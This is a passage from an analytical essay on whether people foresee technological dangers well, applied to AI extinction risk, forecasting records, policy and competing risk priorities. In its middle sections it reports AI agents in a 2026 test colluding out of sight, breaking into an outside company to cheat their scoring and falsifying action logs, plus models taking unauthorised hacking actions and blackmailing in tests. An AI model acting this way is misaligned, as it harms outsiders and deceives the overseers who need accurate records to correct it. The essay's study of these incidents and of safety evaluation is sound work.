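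A warning multiplies the odds that a technology is dangerous by the share of dangerous technologies people warn about, divided by the share of harmless ones they warn about. Here the factor is 95/60, or about 1.6. If people warned about everything, the factor would be 1 and we could ignore all warnings. It falls below 1 only if people warn about a larger share of harmless technologies than of dangerous ones, and nobody has shown that they do.

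These percentages are only illustrative, and the result depends heavily on how often people warn about harmless technologies. If people warned about only 10 per cent of these, a third of all warnings would be true. Habitual doomsaying therefore makes the true warnings harder to pick out. Warnings from more selective sources deserve more weight, and Mazur's work suggests that ordinary research at recognised institutions is one such source.

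The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose has described a "crying wolf problem" in AI safety, in which companies keep releasing new systems, no catastrophe follows, and people stop listening to warnings. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it nine months later without any great harm. But OpenAI had warned about fake news and spam, not extinction. People who warn of extinction have seldom predicted it by a date that has already passed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2023 that machines might become cleverer than people in 5 to 20 years, so nobody can call his forecast wrong before 2043.

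Yudkowsky is a partial exception. He once claimed that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", as Shariatmadari (2025) recalls in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*. He now avoids giving dates for AI, which protects him from another failed prediction but makes his forecasts harder to check. His record is a good reason not to take his word for anything, but it doesn't refute his arguments. Shariatmadari points out that a serial doom-monger can still be right.

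### Do the people who warn about AI believe it?

Levy thinks we should take the argument from failed predictions seriously up to a point. People enjoy stories about the end of the world, so they may accept a prediction of doom on weaker evidence than they should. He asks what evidence believers rely on, how they behave and how many experts agree. Relatively few experts accepted Paul Ehrlich's forecast of famine. In the 1970s, almost none expected a new ice age, although sceptics often say they did, and most climate papers from that decade predicted warming.

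On this third test, the fear of AI does better than Ehrlich's famine. In 2023 many senior researchers signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) note in *The Problem* that the signatories included Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. But these researchers have no equivalent of the temperature records that climate scientists use. Hinton has put the risk at 10 per cent within twenty years on one occasion and at more than 50 per cent on another.

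Their behaviour is also hard to interpret. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sutskever signed the statement about extinction and then founded a company to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He may doubt the danger, or he may think someone will build it anyway and he would do it more safely. Levy's test can identify people who are merely enjoying themselves, but it can't tell us which of these two explanations is right.

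### Is the case for AI doom unfalsifiable?

Another complaint is that no evidence could ever count against the fear of AI. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Neither side is neutral. Barnett and his colleagues run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they mention that their own critics accuse them of destroying the world.

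Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can train a machine to behave well without controlling the aims it ends up with. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who like ice cream. A machine with strange aims might behave well while it is weak and then, once it is powerful enough, kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those aims.

Barnett and colleagues think evolution is a bad comparison for AI training. Evolution can change a brain only through the genes, which contain far less information than the brain learns in a lifetime. Training adjusts every connection in an artificial network directly, so they think it is more like bringing up a child. A child who grows up where everyone condemns lending money at interest will probably condemn it too. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite AI systems that blackmailed people, cheated at programming,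 flattered users or praised Hitler, but Barnett and colleagues reply that these are human vices and don't suggest alien aims.

Barnett and colleagues mainly object to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat AI's good behaviour. Millions of people use AI every day and almost never catch it plotting against them. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this proves little, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a co-worker who brings home-made cookies to the office is trying to poison everyone. He might be, but there is no reason to think so without specific evidence.

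Yudkowsky and Soares can, without contradiction, treat bad behaviour as stronger evidence than good behaviour, but they can't ignore good behaviour altogether. Suppose that an AI with dangerous hidden aims would misbehave seriously in 10 per cent of tests, and a safe one in 5 per cent. One case of misbehaviour would double the odds that the AI's aims are dangerous. One clean test would lower those odds by only about 5 per cent, because a dangerous AI would pass 90 per cent of tests and a safe one 95 per cent. Fifty independent clean tests, however, would cut the odds to about a fifteenth of their original value.

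The dispute is about whether the tests are independent. If a machine behaves well because it is too weak to gain anything by behaving badly, it will pass all fifty tests for the same reason, and the fifty passes will provide little more evidence than one. The cookies are a poor comparison because people know from long experience of colleagues that very few are poisoners, but nobody has experience of machines that could overpower humanity.

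Barnett and colleagues also complain that the book has no clear premises. Yudkowsky, Soares and others at their institute had set some out in *The Problem*, first published in February 2025, seven months before the book. They claim that AI abilities have no ceiling at the human level, that superintelligent AI would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong goals, that building such machines would be lethally dangerous, and that governments could still prevent it. People can test the first claim, and AI has already passed the human level in parts of mathematics. Barnett and colleagues dispute the third claim, which is about machines that do not yet exist.

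One reader of their essay argued that some dangers may appear only in very capable systems. Evolution, for example, didn't make people want as many children as possible, but this had little effect until people were clever enough to invent contraception. Barnett and colleagues expect to see problems in time, because they think AI will pass through a long stage in which it can resist some human control but can't take over, much like a large company such as Microsoft. Developers have made each generation of chatbots more obedient by finding and correcting faults. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the corrections must still work on the first machine powerful enough to take over, because nobody could try again if they failed. How reassuring the intermediate stage is depends on how long it lasts and how clearly the faults show.

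### What forecasters expected of AI

According to Landau-Taylor, the idea that clever machines might replace humanity is old, and people who warn about AI have added little to it except the claim that such machines are coming soon. He doubts that anyone can know this, and he cites the forecasting researchers Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock for the view that we learn nothing from collecting many people's guesses about superintelligence.

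Karger and Tetlock also helped to run the largest tournament on such questions, described in Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*. Specialists and "superforecasters" spent four months in 2022 estimating threats to humanity and trying to persuade one another. Superforecasters are generalists with an excellent record on short-term questions, usually about politics and economics. The specialists' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The participants had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group changed the other's estimates much.

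By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI actually achieved.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on exam questions in many subjects (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
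| Score on questions about long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, but each result favoured the specialists by a factor of two to four. The four results probably have a common cause, the rapid improvement of language models, so we can't multiply these factors as if they were independent.

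Across all 38 questions, the specialists and the superforecasters were about equally accurate, and the average individual in either group did worse than a simple forecast of no change. The specialists expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. A kilogram of hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 in 2024, while the specialists had expected $3.50 and the superforecasters $4.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the specialists by more.

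Participants who did well on the tournament's early questions were no more or less worried about the long term than those who did badly. The organisers had hoped that accuracy on these questions would show whose estimates of extinction to trust, but it did not. One likely reason is that the AI questions were about how quickly AI would improve, and someone can be right about that but wrong about whether it will turn against people.

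More recent forecasts were also too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked eighteen months of them, including his own. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, and AI researchers did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic: what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd expected AI to solve 32 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had solved 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem of the kind that carries a million-dollar Millennium Prize. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

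Forecasters did better over shorter periods. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares median forecasts with results at the end of that year. On FrontierMath, the median forecast was 40 per cent and AI scored 40.7. Forecasters made their largest error on a hacking test, where they expected 62 per cent and AI scored 82. Todd points out that most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have much effect on employment or economic growth.

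These records weaken one common reason for dismissing the warnings, that people who fear AI exaggerate how fast it is improving. *AI 2027*, a scenario with one version that ends in catastrophe, has been among the most accurate forecasts, and Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as it described. But only its forecasts of AI's abilities have come close to being right so far.

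### The break-in of July 2026

Until recently, almost all the evidence about AI systems acting against people's wishes came from invented scenarios such as the blackmail test. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit weaknesses in software, some of the agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found during six days at OpenAI. Two of them work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous AI abilities, and the third for Redwood Research.

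Faults in the test made some of the agents' tasks impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. They divided up work, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, though their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised it as outside their assignment. They seem to have been looking mainly for clues about how the test would score them, so that they could cheat. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and the investigators found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records they checked.

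The incident shows that AI agents can cooperate on a large scale against their developers' intentions, harm outsiders and hide some of what they do. It doesn't show that they wanted power or meant to hurt anyone. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had named cheating for rewards as a plausible risk, so they could fit the incident into their view. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) emphasises that the agents acquired resources, chose leaders and made sacrifices for the group. Each side can explain the incident afterwards, but neither predicted it, so their explanations are weaker evidence for their views.

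The attack surprised Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, even though she had studied the risks of AI for years. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she calls it a "major warning shot" that might be the last. Nobody had to die to produce this evidence, unlike the evidence about asbestos in 1930, and it supports the hope of Barnett and colleagues that problems will show up early. But the agents had been communicating for days before the attack, which suggests that developers may not notice problems quickly. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers also doubt that better security alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

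The investigators say they had so many records that they relied on AI tools to read them, and that these tools were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say they noted any other important removals. They also did not establish why training had produced such behaviour. METR explains in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* that to find out, researchers would need to run the same models again, search the training data and perhaps retrain models with parts of it removed.

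Claude models have also harmed outsiders during hacking tests. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 test runs (21 per cent) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The testers had turned on internet access and switched off the usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million of the company's own records, which found only four incidents of comparable severity, all in tests that a partner had accidentally connected to the internet. In most of those records, however, the model had little chance to do any harm. The rate is therefore about one in five of the institute's test runs or one in 120 million of Anthropic's records,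 and we can't infer from either figure how a more capable model would behave in ordinary use.

### Low risk from weak machines

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment as low, up from very low in February, The Next Web reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases the August rating on a chain of claims, including that the models probably can't do much in secret and that serious hidden misalignment is very unlikely. One limitation the company lists is that models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as the models grow.

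METR reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or its success in training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

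An inspector might similarly call a dam safe because the reservoir is still low, which shows little about whether the dam will hold as the water rises. The review is good evidence against the idea that the models of July 2026 were about to destroy humanity. It is much less reassuring about later models, especially since forecasters have tended to underestimate how fast AI improves. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, also rates the catastrophic risk from the July models as low. But METR thinks these models may already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning of AI speeding up AI research.

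The October review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication, but it removed nothing from it. A more basic difficulty, Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI would try to escape human control, and companies seldom make safety claims that anyone can cleanly verify or refute. A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe or because training taught it to pass such tests. Barnett and colleagues' complaint about untestable claims therefore applies to the companies' reassurances as well as to the warnings.

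## What does this mean for the priority given to AI risk?

If people are good at foreseeing the worst that a technology can do, someone might conclude that we should heed the warnings about AI because they are probably right. But someone else might conclude that governments and companies can see the danger too and will deal with it, so anyone with time or money to spare should work on something else.

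The first conclusion assumes that people are good at imagining a danger and judging its probability. The second also assumes that they are good at acting on it, which doesn't follow from their being good at foreseeing it. By 1931 the British government understood what asbestos dust did to workers' lungs, but it then hardly enforced its own rules for decades.

The two people may also be answering different questions. Someone can think fire is a terrible danger and still not join the fire brigade, because the town already has enough firefighters. To decide what to work on, a person needs to know how much difference more work would make.

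### Where the next million dollars does the most good

The benefit of extra work on a danger is the probability of the disaster times its size times the share of the risk that the work removes. That share is usually larger for a *neglected* problem, one that receives little work relative to its size, because people tend to take the easiest and most effective precautions first.

Suppose a town has $1 million to spend on safety. It could strengthen its dam, which already has a large repair fund because everyone has seen a film about a dam bursting. Or it could clean up solvent that may be leaking from an old factory towards the drinking wells, a problem that hardly anyone finds interesting. All the figures in the table are invented.

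| | Dam | Wells |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster in the next ten years | 10% | 20% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average deaths to expect | 100 | 20 |
| Already spent on prevention | $100 million | $100,000 |
| Share of the risk that another $1 million removes | 0.1% | 25% |
| Average lives saved by another $1 million | 0.1 | 5 |

The dam is five times as dangerous as the wells, but the money would save fifty times as many lives if spent on the wells. The dam's vividness matters only because it has already attracted so much money.

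However, neglect is only a clue. If an inspector found a crack in the dam, and repairing it for $1 million would halve the risk, the money would save 50 lives, ten times as many as at the wells. Also, some problems receive little money because nobody knows how to solve them. The town should also consider what others will do. If the state will clean up the wells next year anyway, the town's money will save only the people who would have died before then. Someone with sleepwalk bias would underestimate how much others will help.

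When a danger threatens everyone on Earth, its size can outweigh all of this. A 1 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an average of 80 million deaths, so removing a thousandth of that risk would save an average of 80,000 lives. But nobody has measured how much any AI safety project reduces the chance of extinction. Someone who assumes a reduction of a thousandth can justify almost any project, much as Nesse's threshold C/L can be used to justify almost any precaution when the possible loss is enormous.

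### Is anyone dealing with the danger from AI?

In September 2026, 73 per cent of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. Eighty-six per cent supported independent safety standards, even if they delayed development.

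AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) describes a poll from the same month in which 64 per cent of adults held that view, with 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans agreeing. Only 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. This agreement between the parties may not last. Since 2023, concern that AI will end humanity has risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but has stayed at about 45 per cent among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

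Few people seem to vote on this worry. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a survey of 3,008 registered voters, of whom 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction and 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, which leaves about 2 per cent who did both. So only about one in fourteen of those who thought extinction likely named AI, hardly a larger share than among other voters. By Levy's test of what people do about their beliefs, most of those who say extinction is likely don't seem to believe it very firmly.

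Voters who do care have no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found that 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21 per cent the Republicans, while 39 per cent trusted neither. Warnings of extinction may also be a poor way to get people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports that when messages were tested on 1,063 people, existential risk was the least effective theme in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise people.

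Far more money is going into AI than into regulating it or making it safe. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (March 2026) reported that Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion as companies rushed to deploy the technology. There is no comparable public total for work on preventing AI catastrophes, but if it were $1 billion, the ratio would be 650 to 1. That ratio would not prove that the next safety project is worth funding, because much of the $650 billion pays for buildings and chips, and safety researchers may run short of good ideas before they run short of money.

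AI billionaires, including the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also spent tens of millions of dollars before the 2026 midterm elections on electing friendly candidates and lobbying for light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

Governments have passed some laws to address AI risk. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires the makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks. In the same year, California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required safety testing and made companies liable for catastrophes. A milder California law passed the next year requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that even leaders of AI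 companies were calling for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, but that President Trump resisted because he feared China would gain an advantage.

Companies test their models and publish reports about the risks, although METR thought Anthropic's report was not enough to confidently rule out misalignment. MIT researchers who recently surveyed AI experts plan to check whether companies' precautions match the experts' concern. Until somebody checks, the claim that companies are managing the danger well rests mostly on trust, and 74 per cent of the people in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

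### Why people may see a danger and not act

Competition can stop people from acting even when they all agree about the danger. Suppose a company is about to release an AI system, and a three-month safety check would on average prevent $500 million of harm. The delay would lose the company $100 million in sales to its rivals. Other people would suffer most of any harm, so the check would save the company only $20 million in lawsuits and lost customers. Managers who foresee the harm may therefore still skip the check, because it would lose the company $80 million even though society as a whole would gain.

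A law that required the same check of every company would remove most of the loss, since no rival could get ahead by skipping it. Peter Slattery, one of the MIT researchers, says in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) that competition leaves companies and governments with little reason to slow down, and that laws or treaties may be necessary. Slattery calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" in Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*. A national law can't solve the whole problem, because countries compete too, as Trump's objection shows.

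Lack of time is another obstacle. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years after the first warning about the ozone layer, and Britain regulated asbestos dust 33 years after Lucy Deane's report. There may be less time to respond to AI, because it has often improved faster than forecasters expected. If a treaty takes five years to negotiate and enforce, people have to see and believe the warning signs at least five years before the disaster.

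Governments can also move quickly when they are frightened enough, as American officials did over swine flu in 1976. Jain expects public opinion on AI to change fast once people see the effects in their own lives, as he says it did on abortion after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. But a colleague of his worries that opinion won't shift until there is a crisis. That might be soon enough to deal with mass unemployment, which people would notice, but it would be too late to stop a machine that had already taken control.

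On this evidence, it is too early to leave AI to others. The public wants action and some laws exist, but companies and countries are racing to develop AI, and a race is one of the situations in which people are least likely to take precautions against the dangers they foresee. This doesn't show that every worried person should work on AI. Someone who has no skills useful for reducing AI risk, and no AI project to fund, may do more good working on the wells.

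### Does Skynet use up people's worry?

Many critics object that dramatic warnings draw attention away from other harms. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in the journal *Nature* that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Today's risks include biased decisions about people, faked pornography and misinformation.

*On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* (Agar and Vilaça, 2025) gives the argument a psychological basis. Agar and Vilaça borrow the idea of a "finite pool of worry" from the psychologist Elke Weber, who wrote that people have only a small amount of attention to divide among their concerns. Charismatic dangers get more than their share, just as Siberian tigers attract more conservationists than the endangered sandy blind mole-rat. Agar and Vilaça fear that people worry too much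 about Skynet, a charismatic danger, and too little about climate change, which isn't charismatic because people in rich countries experience it mostly as bad weather.

They distinguish worry that grows because of new evidence from worry that grows for any other reason. A scientific paper showing that a deadly fungus had begun to infect mice would be a good reason to worry more about that fungus, but *The Last of Us*, a television series in which a fungus destroys civilisation, is not. They think the arrival of ChatGPT was a good reason to worry somewhat more about AI, and that some of the remaining worry comes from *The Terminator*.

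This is the objection to fictional evidence again, and it is sound. But Agar and Vilaça say they make no estimate of the risk from AI, and without one they can't show that people worry about it too much. A film can also raise worry from far too little to almost enough. Agar and Vilaça accept that *The Day After Tomorrow* may have done some good in this way, although its science was absurd.

If people can only worry so much, worrying more about extinction should make them worry less about other harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Everyone then rated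 what AI could do and, in the later experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

The headlines about existential risk made people more worried about it, raising their ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be due to chance, given the number of hypotheses the researchers were testing.

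One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a scale from 1 to 10, just short of statistical significance. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and also not statistically significant. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent sign of distraction. People thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

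Reading five headlines is much less exposure than years of films and news. The ratings also didn't require participants to choose between dangers. Someone can rate every danger ten out of ten, but has limited time to campaign about them. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that hearing about one AI danger makes people stop caring about another, but weaker evidence about how people divide their time.

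### Ministers and research budgets

A government has to make choices that survey respondents don't. A parliament may have time for only one bill about AI in a year, and a research council that hires a specialist in machine deception may not be able to hire one in discrimination as well. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation.

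Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers about existential risk from AI, believe talk of extinction has already influenced policy. They note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated a warning about extinction to the European Parliament in 2023. But the AI law the European Union passed the following year also sets rules for the use of AI in hiring and policing. They also list Andreessen among the people whose political connections brought existential risk to the centre of American policy, but his spending on candidates who favour light regulation suggests that this was not his aim.

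*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) goes through the distraction argument step by step. In one version, talk of doom makes AI look powerful, which attracts investment and so distracts people from present harms. The paper argues that ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk of doom. It accepts that executives could distract people from these harms by opposing regulation while promising to regulate themselves, but they could do this whatever dangers they talked about.

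Some precautions also work against several dangers at once. An independent inspector who can examine a company's models may find that one discriminates against job applicants and that another helps people make weapons. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concerns about AI generally support each other in this way. That is plausible for inspections and accident-reporting rules, but less so for research money. Nobody has compared budgets before and after the warnings of 2023 to see who gained and lost, so the claim about institutions is unsettled.

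### Losing influence a little at a time

Dramatic stories could also distort priorities among the dangers of AI itself. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that the well-known books on superintelligence tell wonderful stories, which makes the subject easy to talk about, but that the greatest risk may come from something else.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes an undramatic disaster. At present, economies and governments serve people fairly well because they depend on people. Someone can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn a living, and she has the money because an employer needs her work. In the United States, workers receive about 60 per cent of national output, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent.

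If AI can do almost every job better and more cheaply, companies that keep human workers will lose business to those that don't. People then lose their wages and their power to strike or boycott. A government that gets its taxes from AI companies instead of workers has less reason to listen to citizens. The companies can use their wealth to influence politicians and public opinion, which makes it harder for voters to change course. In a milder version, people remain comfortable but no longer decide anything important. In the worst version, machines outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford to live.

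Humans could gradually lose control to AI systems even if none of them rebelled, so teaching each system to obey its owner would not prevent it. Christiano describes a similar scenario. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it, which would make the problem neglected but perhaps also very hard.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction. A *decisive* risk comes from a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent machine. An *accumulative* risk comes from many smaller harms that together pass a critical threshold. In her example, people use AI for manipulation, surveillance and cyberattacks while it disrupts the economy. Each problem makes society less able to cope with the next, until it collapses.

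If Kasirzadeh is right, much of the quarrel over whether existential risk distracts from present harms rests on a mistake. The smaller harms in her account are the ones critics want governments to deal with now, so dealing with them would also reduce an existential risk.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in both accounts each harm makes the others worse while hardly anyone organises to stop it. He thinks so little resistance is unlikely, given how often people have fought over new technology. He also warns that people might react so strongly to the expectation of powerful AI that the conflict did more damage than the AI itself, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank when everyone withdraws their money.

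This objection applies Schubert's complaint about sleepwalking to a slow disaster. The polls give it some support, since most Americans already want AI to slow down. But Kulveit and colleagues anticipated it, arguing that people might notice the problem and still fail to stop it, because their economic and political power would be shrinking at the same time. It is a bad sign that so few voters treat AI as a leading issue while they still have both kinds of power.

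### What 272 experts feared most

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of AI dangers so far. In it, 272 specialists from 37 countries answered three rounds of questions between September and November 2025. After each round, they saw one another's answers and reasons and could revise their own, a procedure called the Delphi method. For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030.

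On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if governments and companies carry on as they are. A catastrophe in this study could fall far short of the end of the world. An outcome counted as one if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did comparable harm that is hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. Hurricane Katrina cost more than $100 billion in 2005. A fraud or a software failure could therefore qualify without killing anyone.

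The definition partly explains why these figures differ from those from forecasting tournaments. Tournament estimates of the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 800 million people by 2030 ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent.

The 18 probabilities should not be added together. If each risk had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent if the risks were independent, but only 10 per cent if they all happened together or not at all. The categories overlap, so one disaster might account for several of the 18. For example, a terrorist attack with a virus designed using AI could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

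The table shows how the experts' average estimates changed for five of the risks when they assumed that governments and companies would take sensible, cost-effective precautions. *Dangerous capabilities* means abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could lead to mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes | With precautions |
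|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 17% | 7% |

Even with precautions, environmental harm stayed at 12 per cent, and inequality and unemployment at 11. These undramatic risks ranked slightly above misalignment, the danger in *The Terminator*, though the estimates are too uncertain for the order to mean much. The public does not seem preoccupied with that danger either. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52 per cent were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 per cent about AI agents acting on their own.

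The bias may still exist in a subtler form. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine how a cyberattack could become a catastrophe than how a slow social change could. If so, they will have rated gradual dangers too low.

All the figures may also be too high. The participants were experts on AI risk with no track record as forecasters, and some had volunteered. Each rated only the risks in their own field, which they may consider especially important. They disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe, and a worried minority can raise an average a lot. If a fifth of the experts said 50 per cent and the rest said 2.5 per cent, the average would be 12 per cent. Vasco Grilo, a reader of Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), asked how much the estimates would change if they covered every cause and not just AI. If they would hardly change, the experts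 may be blaming AI for cyberattacks and unemployment that would happen anyway.

The study also doesn't show which risk should get the next million dollars, because the researchers did not ask how easily each could be reduced. The fall from 17 to 7 per cent for competition between developers hints that rules to limit that competition would help a lot. But the experts had to imagine the precautions for themselves, and a high estimate has more room to fall than a low one.

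### Should people look for dangers that nobody has imagined?

A list of 24 risks can include only those that somebody has thought of. British planners largely overlooked homelessness, for example, and Deane did not foresee that asbestos caused cancer. A danger that nobody has imagined is also completely neglected, so the first people to think of it may do a great deal of good.

Agar and Vilaça propose "imagination insurance", which means collecting as many possible causes of extinction as people can think of before deciding which to worry about. They would ask people all over the world, because Hollywood has spread the same few stories so widely. One of them had visited Tonga and found that people there thought about the future in ways unfamiliar to him.

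In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) propose a more detailed plan to correct what they call the Lucretius problem, the habit of expecting only the kinds of disaster that have already happened. One team would write detailed stories of AI catastrophes, and a separate team of insurance underwriters would estimate the probability and damage of each. The teams would repeat this regularly so that fewer dangers go unimagined.

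American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, the government asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and radioactive caesium exploded at a particular street corner in Atlanta at eleven on a Tuesday morning. That exact event will almost certainly never happen, but an insurer can use it to find out how many of its customers are in one neighbourhood.

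Keeping the two teams separate is a sensible answer to the problem with stories. The writers can make the details as vivid as they like, because someone else decides how likely the story is. Carpenter and colleagues expect this to calm some fears as well as raise new ones, because an underwriter may give a frightening story a very low probability. However, underwriters usually rely on records of past losses, and they would have none for an AI catastrophe.

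Bareis and colleagues would rather spend less time on worst cases. They think nobody can prove or disprove such distant scenarios, and that many of the papers they reviewed make bold claims with little support. They would instead study how people use AI now, who owns it, what infrastructure it depends on and how much power the largest companies have, since any future disaster would have to develop from these conditions. This would produce firmer evidence, but it could miss a danger that depends on abilities AI doesn't yet have.

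False alarms are a more serious objection. Suppose a team imagines 1,000 dangers, of which one is real, and its checks wrongly confirm 5 per cent of the others. It will end up with about fifty false alarms and at most one real danger. A government that acted on all of them would waste a lot of money and might do harm, and the public would have good reason to stop listening to warnings.

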